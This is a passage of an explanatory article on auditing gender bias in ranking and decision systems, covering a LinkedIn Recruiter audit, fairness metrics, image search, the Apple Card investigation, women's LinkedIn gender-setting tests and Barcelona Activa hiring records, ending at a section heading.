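When a recruiter searches for candidates, the platform's algorithm determines which people appear, and researchers can study its choices by running searches themselves. They send a fixed list of queries to the live service, save the results in order and label each person shown as a woman or a man. They then compare women's share of the results with a baseline, the share they would expect from a fair system.

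The method records the list real users see, including any correction the company applies before displaying it. But like other scraping audits, it doesn't show what caused a gap, and the size of the gap it measures depends on the baseline.

### A recruiter's view of LinkedIn

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) believe their paper, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, is the first independent study of the tool recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. A recruiter enters a job title or a set of skills and gets a ranked list of members, 25 to a page. According to LinkedIn's publications, some of them several years old, the software first retrieves the profiles that match the query, then scores each person on how qualified they seem and how likely they are to answer a recruiter.

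LinkedIn sells the full version of Recruiter only to established companies, for thousands of dollars a year. The researchers used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month after a free trial. They did not tell LinkedIn, despite the legal risks of automated collection. Through their account, they could see only people within three steps of its owner in LinkedIn's network of contacts, about 4.5 million people by their estimate. Anyone further away appeared as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member". They could also view only the first 1,000 results of a search and 2,000 different candidates a day.

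Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran 78 LinkedIn queries from New York and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty queries were plain job titles, such as "pharmacist" or "civil engineer", for which they saved the top 200 results on five consecutive days. The other 38 imitated real recruiters' searches. The researchers used a language model to turn job adverts into combinations of titles and skills, then narrowed each query until they could save the whole list and count the women in it. Their software did not open any profiles, because LinkedIn adjusts later results based on what a recruiter clicks on.

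### Guessing gender from first names

The researchers had no record of anyone's gender, so they inferred it from first names. They assigned each candidate the sex more common for that name in US Social Security data. They looked up missing names in two commercial databases, but 600 people (2.3%) still had no label. Two of the researchers also labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and any photographs, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 95% of cases.

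The hand labels are guesses too, so the 95% measures agreement between two methods, not accuracy. Agreement was much lower for race, where automatic labels in four categories matched the hand labels only 65.5% of the time. LinkedIn also has difficulty determining race. About 6% of its US members have reported theirs, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), and those who did may not be typical.

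If 5% of labels are wrong, a page of 25 people has one or two who are mislabelled. As in the LinkedIn advert test, mistakes that are equally common for women and men only make a real gap look slightly smaller. Mistakes would do more damage if they were concentrated in one part of the ranking, for example because the top results included more people with names that are rare in the US.

Researchers can also use the probability that a name belongs to a man instead of assigning each person a gender. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) does this for 692 lists from a résumé search engine, collected with 35 search terms in 20 US cities. A candidate whose name has a 60% probability of belonging to a man counts as 0.6 of a man.

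### Two measures of an uneven ranking

Suppose a search returns 8 women and 12 men, and 3 of the first ten results are women. Women make up 40% of the whole list but 30% of the first ten. The deviation from group proportion is the difference between these shares, here 10 percentage points.

LinkedIn's own measure, skew, uses a ratio. For the first *k* places,

skew@*k* = ln(share of the first *k* places / expected share)

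For the first ten, this is ln(0.3/0.4), or about −0.29, for women and ln(0.7/0.6), or about 0.15, for men. MinSkew@*k* is the lower of the two, −0.29, and measures how far the worse-off sex falls short. Raising *e* to that power gives the ratio, 0.75, so women have three-quarters of the expected number of places.

| First places counted | Women among them | Deviation for women | MinSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
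| 5 | 1 | 20 points | −0.69 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 points | −0.29 |
| 15 | 5 | 6.7 points | −0.18 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention* reports that the more results a user of the résumé search engine sees, the more likely the ranking is to count as fair. The same ranking can look very uneven to a recruiter who reads five names and perfectly even to one who reads all twenty, so an auditor needs some idea of how far down the list recruiters read.

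### The correction LinkedIn described in 2019

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) described how LinkedIn re-ranks candidates by gender. The system takes each sex's share of the retrieved candidates as its target and fills the list one place at a time. Among the first *k* places, the number of candidates of each sex should be between its target share times *k* rounded down and the same figure rounded up. If one sex is about to fall below its minimum, the system adds that sex's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any sex still below its maximum.

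In the example, the first four places stay the same. At the fifth place, the minimum for women rises to 0.4 × 5 = 2, but the list has only one woman so far, so the system moves the next woman up from seventh place. The first ten places include four women, or 40%.

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, giving the corrected lists to a randomly chosen half. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%, and the average MinSkew@100 improved from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off sex went from about 77% of its expected places to 99%. This improvement is unsurprising because the method adjusts what MinSkew measures. The more informative result is that recruiters sent about as many messages as before and got about as many positive replies, so the correction did not noticeably make the lists less useful to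 them. LinkedIn then extended it to all recruiters.

### What outsiders found on the first pages

Behzad and colleagues found that in nearly every job-specific search, women had a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. Results for the plain job titles were more mixed. Women were scarce in the top ranks for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were scarce there for human resources managers and interior designers.

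The average gap was modest. In the first 25 places of the job-specific searches, women fell 4.6 percentage points short of their share of the list and men fell 1.1 points short. When the researchers put the candidates from all their searches in random order, the shortfalls were 2.7 points for women and 3.1 for men. Both sexes can fall short at once, probably because some places go to anonymous profiles, which count as neither. Compared with a random order, women lost about 2 points and men gained about 2, or half a person on a page of 25. Individual searches varied widely.

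The audit's MinSkew results were more dramatic, averaging −0.360 for the first 25 places and −0.213 for the first 100, both significantly worse than the −0.011 LinkedIn had reported. But MinSkew is never positive, and chance nearly always leaves one sex short. A random order drawn from a large pool with 40% women has an average MinSkew@25 of about −0.19, so chance could produce a good part of the audit's figure for the first 25 places. An average MinSkew also doesn't show which sex was worse off. The test is good evidence that the lists these researchers saw lacked the balance LinkedIn reported in 2019, but the comparison with random order is better evidence of how women fared.

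Some unevenness near the top is unavoidable. If 40% of candidates are women, the first place still goes to one person, and the closest match in the first three places is one woman, or 33%. Even in the first 25 places, a search with 30% women can't do better than a MinSkew of −0.03. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the smallest possible skew at each rank and found that women were still under-represented at the top.

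Hidden profiles could also mislead an auditor, because LinkedIn might balance the full list by gender while a Recruiter Lite user sees only part of it. The researchers therefore looked separately at 12 searches in which fewer than 1% of candidates were hidden, and women's skew was again sharply negative in many early ranks. All but one of these searches were for jobs in software, data or artificial intelligence, so the evidence least affected by hidden profiles comes from a narrow part of the labour market.

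Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still applies some correction for gender, because the gap faded further down the lists. This is weak evidence, since the gap in any ranking must disappear once everyone is listed. Six of the eight searches they chose for having nearly complete lists returned fewer than 200 people, so the first 75 places covered about half of each list. The fading is also less clear in the averages, where women in the job-specific searches were still 5.3 points short at rank 100, compared with 3.2 in a random order.

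The audit doesn't show why women ranked lower. The men near the top may have had more relevant experience, or LinkedIn may have predicted that women were less likely to answer. To find out, the researchers wanted to add fake profiles that differed only in gender, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult.

### Who is still there the next day

A recruiter may repeat a search later in the week, so Behzad and colleagues also measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top results who are no longer there on a later day. If ten women are in the top 25 on Monday and four of them have dropped out of it by Tuesday, women's churn is 40%. In the job-specific searches, an average of 45% of the women and 38% of the men had left the top 25 after one day. Across all the days compared, and allowing for the time elapsed, women's churn was about 7 percentage points higher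 than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50. The two groups' churn did not differ significantly in the top 75 or top 100.

Women's lower positions within the page may explain part of this. Someone in 24th place drops out of the top 25 after slipping two places, while someone in third place has to slip 23. The researchers also could not tell whether a person had dropped in the ranking or found a job.

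If women's share of the page stays the same, another woman replaces each one who leaves, so higher churn means that more women appear, each for a shorter time. This is not necessarily a loss for women as a group, but it is a disadvantage to any woman a recruiter meant to come back to.

### Women and men in image search

The same design works for image searches, where the possible harm is a misleading portrayal rather than a lost interview. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, found that image results exaggerated gender stereotypes and under-represented women. They ran the searches in July 2013 and used the top 100 results for each job, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). The average shortfall across 45 occupations was slight, but women were significantly under-represented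 in a few, including chief executive, according to the copy of the university's announcement in the AI Incident Database. Kay and colleagues also found that changing the proportion of women in the results could change people's estimates of how many women do a job.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared how old women and men look in Google Images results. In August 2020 they searched for 3,495 kinds of people, such as doctors and neighbours, using new accounts with no search history, and saved the top 100 pictures for each. Software cropped the faces, and three people judged the sex and age group of each one. On average, women looked younger than men by 0.37 of an age group, with groups such as 25–34 and 35–54.

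To check whether the judges had underestimated women's ages, Guilbeault and colleagues used pictures of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 5.35 years younger in Google's, so misjudged ages can't explain the whole pattern. Celebrities are a special case, though, because film and television may favour younger women in a way that other fields, such as accountancy, do not.

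US census data show no clear age difference between working women and men. The data do not give age and sex together for each occupation, so the researchers compared pictures and workers by industry. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but in Google's pictures the men were older. Comparing by industry is coarse, because managers and trainees in the same industry differ in age.

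To test whether the pictures influence people, the researchers asked 459 Americans to search for images on Google and then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. One group searched for pictures of the occupations and the other for unrelated things, such as apples. In the second group, people who thought of an occupation as mostly female guessed an age 2.15 years lower than those who thought of it as mostly male. In the first group, the gap between people who picked a picture of a woman and those who picked a man was 0.84 years wider. This suggests that image search strengthens an existing belief, but participants chose their own pictures, so the sex of the person they saw was not random.

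The association also appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, social roles more closely linked to men were also more closely linked to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns. In the résumé experiment from the same project, ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women 1.6 years younger on average, and less experienced, than men. When it scored résumés, ChatGPT rated young women's higher than young men's, but gave older men the highest scores of all.

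### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose the first page of a search for engineers shows 5 women and 20 men. The table uses invented shares to show how three auditors could judge this page.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Women expected among 25 | Skew for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | 48% | 12 | −0.88 |
| People qualified for the job | 28% | 7 | −0.34 |
| Candidates the search retrieved | 16% | 4 | +0.22 |

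All three auditors would have counted correctly, but the first would report a severe shortage of women, the second a moderate one and the third a slight advantage for women.

Comparing the page with the whole workforce shows how far engineering is from equal representation, but most of that gap may have arisen long before the LinkedIn search. The qualified pool is closer to what most people mean by a fair search, but it is the hardest baseline to measure because nobody has a list of everyone who could do the job. Behzad and colleagues substituted national figures for the people already working in each occupation. This produced much larger gaps than comparing the early ranks with the top 200 results, though the pattern was similar. National figures may not fit New York, and they reflect past hiring, so a field that has long turned women away would have a low baseline for women.

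Geyik and colleagues treat the people a search retrieves as the qualified pool. LinkedIn can count these people easily, but this choice hides anything that went wrong during retrieval. In the table, women are 28% of qualified people but only 16% of those retrieved. That could happen if women listed fewer of their skills and so matched the recruiter's keywords less often. Re-ranking could bring the first page to exactly 16% women without adding any of the qualified women the search missed. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, cite research which found that fairer re-ranking is unlikely to make up fully for biased retrieval, and that getting into the candidate set matters more for exposure than position within it.

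The census is a sensible baseline for checking whether image search results for a job resemble the people who do it. But this comparison can't show whether Google's ranking widened the gap between the pictures and the workforce, because websites may already publish more pictures of young women and old men. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the top 100 pictures with all the pictures Google could have shown for the same search. Some people would also want Google to change results that match the census exactly, if they show mostly men for a job that mostly men do.

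LinkedIn has also proposed a test that needs no target share. Under this test, described in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), people with the same score should have the same outcomes on average, whatever their sex. If women who score 0.6 do better than men who score 0.6, the algorithm is underestimating women. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) applies a version of this standard to the feature that suggests similar profiles, and in it LinkedIn promises to explore audits by vetted outside experts. A ranking can pass this test and still show few women on the first page, so LinkedIn and its outside auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same list. Behzad and colleagues could not have run the test because they could not see the scores or the candidates' outcomes through a Recruiter Lite account.

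## Users' complaints and their own experiments

Users sometimes notice an unequal result before any researcher has studied the system. A wife compares her credit limit with her husband's, or a consultant sees that far fewer people are reading her posts. Their reports concern the deployed system, and their user accounts have real histories, which an auditor's invented profiles lack. Such reports can help a regulator decide what to investigate and can pressure a company to review a decision.

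A single user's report cannot establish bias, however. A woman who gets a striking result doesn't know how many people had the opposite experience, or how the system would have treated her if she had been a man.

### The Apple Card complaints of 2019

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, the Apple Card, in August 2019. Goldman decided who got a card and how much each customer could borrow. On 7 November the tech entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage. Hansson blamed sex discrimination and said customer service could not explain the algorithm. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's although they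 had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal.

The tweets drew many responses, and Goldman reviewed both couples' files again. Within days it raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal. The higher limits don't show that the original ones were discriminatory, because a bank facing public criticism has a reason to raise the limits whatever caused the gap.

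A husband and wife who share finances may still have different borrowing histories, which lenders assess individually, so comparing the couple's results is not a reliable paired test for gender bias. Such comparisons were common with the Apple Card because customers could not add a spouse as a second user. Both spouses had to apply, and Goldman Sachs assessed them separately.

### What the New York regulator found

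The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It analysed Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It also reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained.

The department used regression, which estimates the gap between women and men that remains after adjusting for other differences. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, so the department found no evidence of disparate impact. It also found no evidence of disparate treatment, such as a policy of giving women lower limits.

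Goldman also had to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department. In every case it could name the factors, such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments, and none was unlawful. Spouses who believed they had the same finances typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had just one.

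The department did criticise how Goldman had treated its customers. US law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so a woman with a surprisingly small limit had no way to tell whether the cause was a thin credit file or discrimination. The six-month wait for an appeal made this worse. The department thought that Goldman, under pressure to meet a launch date, had not prepared for the possibility that its model's decisions would surprise people.

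### Questions the regression left open

The department's finding is much stronger evidence than the tweets because it covers everyone who applied in the state, including wives whose limits matched or exceeded their husbands'. But the department did not publish its estimates, the characteristics it adjusted for or how it determined each applicant's sex, so readers cannot judge how large a gap the analysis could have missed, or whether it tested credit limits as thoroughly as approvals.

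The choice of characteristics matters a great deal. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $10,000 to anyone with a long credit history and $4,000 to anyone with a short one. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have long histories, the average limits are

men: 0.6 × $10,000 + 0.4 × $4,000 = $7,600

women: 0.3 × $10,000 + 0.7 × $4,000 = $5,800

Women's average limit is 24% lower, but the gap disappears in a regression that adjusts for credit history. Lenders may lawfully consider credit history, so the adjustment is appropriate for judging whether they broke the law. It cannot show whether women have shorter histories because banks or husbands kept their names off earlier loans. The department acknowledged that credit scores can carry the effects of past discrimination into present decisions. In a statement reproduced by MacDailyNews (2021), its superintendent called the inquiry a reminder of continuing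 disparities in access to credit.

An average over 400,000 people can also hide a problem in a small group, and the department published no separate result for married women. Hansson had said he lived in a community property state, and New York is not one, so his own case was probably not in the data. Banking Dive reported that Goldman had not intentionally discriminated, but the department said it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, intentional or not.

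### Women who switched to male on LinkedIn

In 2025 some women on LinkedIn ran their own tests. The entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans published a post and had two men publish the same one at the same time. Rosseinsky reports in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* that the women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts reached more people. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, while each man's got several thousand impressions (appearances on somebody's screen).

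That autumn many women changed their own profiles to look male. The table combines results from Rosseinsky, Telford and Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*

| User | What she changed | What she reported |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and the wording of old posts, for a week | Views up 399% |
| Lucy Ferguson | First name, to Luke, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days |
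| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only, for about three months | Impressions more than doubled |
| Rachel Maron | Removed her pronouns, then changed the gender setting | 30,717 impressions for content that had got fewer than 150 |
| Cass Cooper | Profile presented as a white man's, then as a Black man's | Reach fell, and fell further as a Black man |

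Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found that some women and men who switched their gender setting saw no meaningful change. Sifted reports that some men who changed their setting to female saw engagement drop, while others saw little or no change.

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, wrote that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. Social Media Today quotes Jain as saying that LinkedIn staff had tested some of the posts and comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced who saw them. Jain added that a side-by-side comparison of posts "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias".

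### Why views can rise after a switch

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the switch from the effects of other changes. Cornish also had ChatGPT rewrite her profile in more stereotypically male language, replacing "clinician advocate" with "driving ethical growth". She had it rewrite old posts that had done badly, then reposted them. A post that does badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better the second time even if nobody changes a word, which is called regression to the mean.

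It may also have affected women who changed nothing except the setting, because a slump often prompted people to try the switch. Suppose a woman's posts usually get 1,000 views, and she tries it after a week in which they got 250. If the next week is normal, her views will have quadrupled.

Posting habits are another confounder. Someone running a test may post more often, choose better topics or reply to more comments. The test also attracts readers because it is a novelty. One woman posted in a stick-on moustache, according to an AFP story carried by Mathrubhumi. Cornish's announcement of her results went viral, and some of the attention gained this way may carry over to later posts.

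Reach normally varies enough from post to post to explain many of the results. In Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird*, one author compares two of their own recent posts. The first got 343 interactions and 28,873 impressions. The second got 251 interactions but 181,026 impressions, more than six times as many. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words each. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, while the top 1% had at least 5,074. Those posts came from many authors, so one person's results will vary less, but a few posts can still account for most of anyone's weekly total.

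Wu and colleagues also compared posts by the same author, which gives some idea of how much rewording matters. A post twice as long got 24% more engagement. Going from no AI writing to entirely AI writing was associated with about 16% more, if their estimate holds over the whole scale. These are correlations, and they concern reactions and comments, not views. Still, both differences are far too small to explain Cornish's fourfold rise. If her new wording did cause most of that rise, it was probably because of the kind of language she adopted, not AI editing or length as such.

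People are also more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. Suppose 1,000 women change the setting and it has no effect. By luck, 40 of them see their views at least quadruple, 40 see them fall to a quarter or less, and 920 see something in between. If 30 of the first group, 5 of the second and 45 of the rest post about it, readers will see 80 reports. Views at least quadrupled in 38% of these reports, but for only 4% of the women who tried. Reports of large rises will also outnumber reports of large falls by six to one, though both were equally common. Counting more reports would not correct this, because the results people share differ from those they don't.

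Gallop and Evans's test avoids several of these problems because everyone posted the same text at the same time. The share of followers reached is a poor measure, since large accounts may have many followers who seldom log in, but the men also did better in absolute numbers. With only four people, though, the gap could come from differences in their networks, how active their followers were or how their earlier posts had done.

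The most interesting cases are Taylor's and Ayling's, because both say they changed only the gender setting. Ayling forgot about the change and didn't look at her figures until months later, so she had little reason to post differently. But neither had a similar account that stayed female for comparison, and Ayling called her own test "in no way scientific". These results justify a proper experiment but are weak evidence about what the setting does.

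### What LinkedIn's denial leaves unanswered

If LinkedIn's statement is true, changing the gender setting alone does not affect reach. But women's posts could still get less reach than comparable posts by men, because other information can act as a proxy for gender. In a technical account of the feed published in March 2026, LinkedIn said that a language model processes the text of each post along with its author's headline, company and industry, and that the ranking excludes demographic attributes (PPC Land, 2026). Women and men differ on average in the industries they work in and may differ in how they write, so a model could learn to favour posts that resemble men's.

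A post's place in the feed also depends on how popular it already is, so if readers respond less to women's posts, the algorithm can reduce those posts' reach. IZA's *Gender bias on social media* (2024) describes an experiment in which male users were more likely to flag women's posts as concerning when the topic was male-dominated. Readers may react to race as well, which might help explain Cooper's result. The Journalist's Resource's *Economists studied racial discrimination in LinkedIn job networking* describes an experiment with more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles, in which people were 13% less likely to accept connection requests from Black men than from white men. Readers' reactions could explain a rise in reach after a user changes their name or photograph, but not after they change a setting that readers don't see.

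LinkedIn told Rosseinsky that it regularly checks its systems for gender disparities across millions of posts. The results would be strong evidence if published, but the company has given no sample sizes, estimates or definition of a disparity. LinkedIn could measure outcomes by gender without ranking by gender, though Social Media Today finds this odd, because any check for a disparity needs data on gender. In its recruiter search, the product that Behzad and colleagues audited, LinkedIn has said it also uses gender to balance the lists.

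Finding a disparity would not oblige LinkedIn to remove it. In Fortune (2020), Saint-Jacques of LinkedIn said that product managers had to consider how a change would affect inequality but did not have to choose the more equal option.

### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test of the gender setting would start with several hundred volunteers who post regularly. A random draw would decide who changes the setting and who keeps it. Those who keep it would make an irrelevant edit to their profiles, in case LinkedIn's software reacts to any update. Everyone would write their posts before the draw, publish them on the same schedule and keep the experiment secret until it was over. Names, photographs and headlines would stay the same.

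The organisers would announce the measure in advance. A good measure would compare each account's total impressions in the two weeks after the draw with its total in the two weeks before, on a logarithmic scale so that one viral post does not dominate the rest. The organisers would then report the result for every volunteer, including those whose impressions fell.

The number of accounts they need in each group is roughly

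*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true effect on the log scale, and σ is the standard deviation of the change in log impressions for an account that has not been altered. The 1.96 is the usual significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The organisers could estimate σ from the volunteers' past figures. The table assumes σ = 0.8, which means views would quadruple by chance in about 4% of accounts, as in the earlier example.

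| True effect of switching to male | Accounts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Views double | about 20 |
| Views rise by 50% | about 60 |
| Views rise by 20% | about 300 |
| Views rise by 10% | about 1,100 |

If the setting typically doubled women's views, as the best-known reports suggest, an experiment with about 40 volunteers could show it. Ruling out a small advantage for men would take thousands. Other groups could change their name and photograph, or only their wording, to separate the effects of readers' reactions and of language from the effect of the setting.

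LinkedIn could answer much of the question without volunteers. It could compare everyone who changed their gender setting with similar members who made other edits, which would avoid selective reporting. It could also run a paired test on its ranking model, changing only the names and pronouns in each post.

In a petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, campaigners have demanded an independent audit of the site's feed. Outside researchers have already analysed 70 million of LinkedIn's feed ranking events without seeing any individual's records, using a system described in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025). They compared industries, but the same system could be used to compare women and men.

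By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either a controlled test of the gender setting or LinkedIn's own figures on it. The closest recent work, *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026), addresses a different question on another social network, Bluesky. It takes 64,853 sets of posts with identical text and compares where the copies ranked in the same feed at the same moment. This holds the content fixed, as Gallop and Evans did, but uses so many posts that one unusually successful post hardly affects the result.

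LinkedIn has kept changing its feed. The newest version uses a language model to recommend posts from people whom users do not follow, according to *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026). An experiment now would therefore test a different system from the one Cornish and the others used in 2025.

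## Analysing the records of real decisions

An organisation's file of past decisions includes everyone it assessed, whereas users who post their own results choose which ones to share. The file also shows what happened to real rather than invented applicants. An analyst who obtains it can calculate women's and men's selection rates at each step, look for gaps in particular jobs and follow them over several years.

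Unlike an experimenter, the analyst can't control how the applicants differ, and can adjust only for differences that somebody recorded. New York's financial regulator could compare Apple Card applicants who had equivalent credit because Goldman Sachs held their credit data. But two large sets of hiring records analysed in papers published in 2026 contain no independent measure of how well each applicant suited the job.

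### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with vacancies. Its staff use TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to search a database of jobseekers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service's records from September 2017 to September 2022. The records contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy, so someone considered for ten jobs appears ten times.

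| Stage | Who decides | What the agency did not record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | The employer sets the requirements, hours and pay | Any check for unfair requirements |
| 2. Assignment | The agency gives the vacancy to one member of staff | How colleagues would have handled it |
| 3. Keywords | The staff member turns the requirements into search terms | The search terms |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | The filters that staff used |
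| 5. Results | TalentClue returns a list of profiles | Who was missing from the list |
| 6. Shortlist | The staff member picks candidates from the list | The reasons for each choice |
| 7. Handover | The employer interviews and hires | Most of what happened next |

TalentClue's filters include sex and age, so staff could have searched for men only. The records do not show whether anyone did.

### Parity in hiring and gaps in shortlisting

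Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that an auditor who looked only at these totals would call the system fair, and that the gaps appear only in shortlisting for particular groups of vacancies and candidates.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
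|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The ratio for candidates aged 46 to 55 is the published figure, although dividing the rounded rates gives 0.78. Women were also matched with lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. The average for women was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12 of those.

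Some of the largest gaps were in individual sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. If those shares come from the same vacancies, women's shortlisting rate was less than half of men's:

(14.6 / 27.0) / (85.4 / 73.0) ≈ 0.46

In healthcare, by contrast, women's share rose from 70.7% of matched candidates to 75.6% of those shortlisted, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.78. Women's share also fell significantly in three other sectors where staff were filling industrial, energy and logistics jobs, and it did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

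The overall parity is in hiring, while most of the hidden gaps are in shortlisting, so the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. Women had the lower shortlisting rate in all four age groups that Galdón-Clavell reports, so they probably had a lower rate overall. The hiring figures are also based on few hires. With hundreds of thousands of registrations, a difference of 1.7 percentage points would have been significant if the file had contained more than about 3,300 hires. If it contained 2,500, the data would be consistent with an impact ratio for women from about 0.86 to 1.01. Some hires are probably missing, because the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist.

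### How much the missing data matters

According to the audit, 24% of the records lack the candidate's gender. But it also reports more than 240,000 women and more than 240,000 men, which would leave only about 3% of the records without a gender. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Even the higher figure would probably not account for the mid-salary gap. If 24% of the mid-salary entries have no gender and half of those are women's, the unlabelled women would need a shortlisting rate 6.4 points higher than the unlabelled men's to cancel the gap of 2 percentage points. That difference would be three times as large as the gap, in the opposite direction. It could arise if staff filled in the gender field differently for the women and men they shortlisted, but nothing in the audit suggests that they did.

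The salary figures are also incomplete. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so many entries must have no recorded salary, and men must have been shortlisted at a higher rate in those entries. Nobody can tell whether women did worse than men there too.

The lack of data on skills and experience is more serious. If the men matched with mid-salary jobs had more relevant experience, staff could have shortlisted them more often without considering gender. The file does include education, and it shows that candidates with degrees or most other higher qualifications were shortlisted at a rate about 40% below that of high school graduates, perhaps because employers had many entry-level vacancies. Women were around 60% of the people with higher qualifications but 37% of those with a secondary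 certificate.

Education alone could therefore produce part of the gap. Suppose there are 100 entries for each level of education, and staff shortlist 6% of the more educated group and 10% of the less educated group, whatever their sex. The results would be

women: (60 × 6% + 37 × 10%) / 97 ≈ 7.5%

men: (40 × 6% + 63 × 10%) / 103 ≈ 8.4%

The impact ratio would be 0.89, about halfway between parity and the ratio in mid-salary jobs. Galdón-Clavell divided the data by salary, sector, contract, education and age, and the published ratios mostly adjust for one of these at a time. A regression could have adjusted for them together, but the audit didn't use one, partly because separate comparisons are easier for the agency's staff to understand and act on, and partly because the file had little information about candidates' suitability. Indirect discrimination law governs whether an employer may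 fairly reject people as overqualified when this affects more women than men.

### Many subgroups and one auditor

Galdón-Clavell tested dozens of subgroups at the usual 5% threshold and reports no correction for the number of tests. With 20 sectors, about one would show a significant gap by chance, so chance can't explain the significant differences in matched salaries in 12 of them. The mid-salary and full-time results each had less than a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance, so they would remain significant after a strict correction for 50 tests. However, these calculations treat every entry as independent, and the same candidates and staff appear repeatedly, so the true uncertainty is larger.

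The paper gives no significance test for the women aged 46 to 55. A gap of 2.9 points would be significant with about 950 independent entries for each sex, and the age group probably had many more. The claim that women's disadvantage grows with age is weaker, because the ratios did not fall steadily. From the youngest group to the oldest, they were 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77.

Whether a ratio falls just above or just below 0.8 matters little. If the mid-salary band had 10,000 entries for each sex, its ratio of 0.786 would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.86. The high-salary ratio of 0.83 is well within that range, so the audit does not show that women did worse in mid-salary jobs than in high-salary ones.

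The finding for non-binary candidates rests on only 285 entries. Staff shortlisted about 10 of them, compared with the 34 expected at men's rate, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to an employer, but this is not surprising, because it forwarded only about one in 200 entries even for Spanish candidates. At that rate, it would have forwarded one or two of the 285.

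Galdón-Clavell is the founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, a company that audits algorithms. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the software Eticas built to help employers comply with New York's audit law. The Barcelona paper criticises that law's audits as too narrow and recommends that organisations monitor their systems continuously, possibly with support from outside evaluators, which Eticas could sell. The audit was part of an EU-funded research project, so its author did not depend on TalentClue for funding. The commercial interest is a reason to examine how the results were selected, though not to doubt the counts. The paper's list of five disparities that a total would miss does not include healthcare, where men were at a disadvantage.

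### Software, staff or employers

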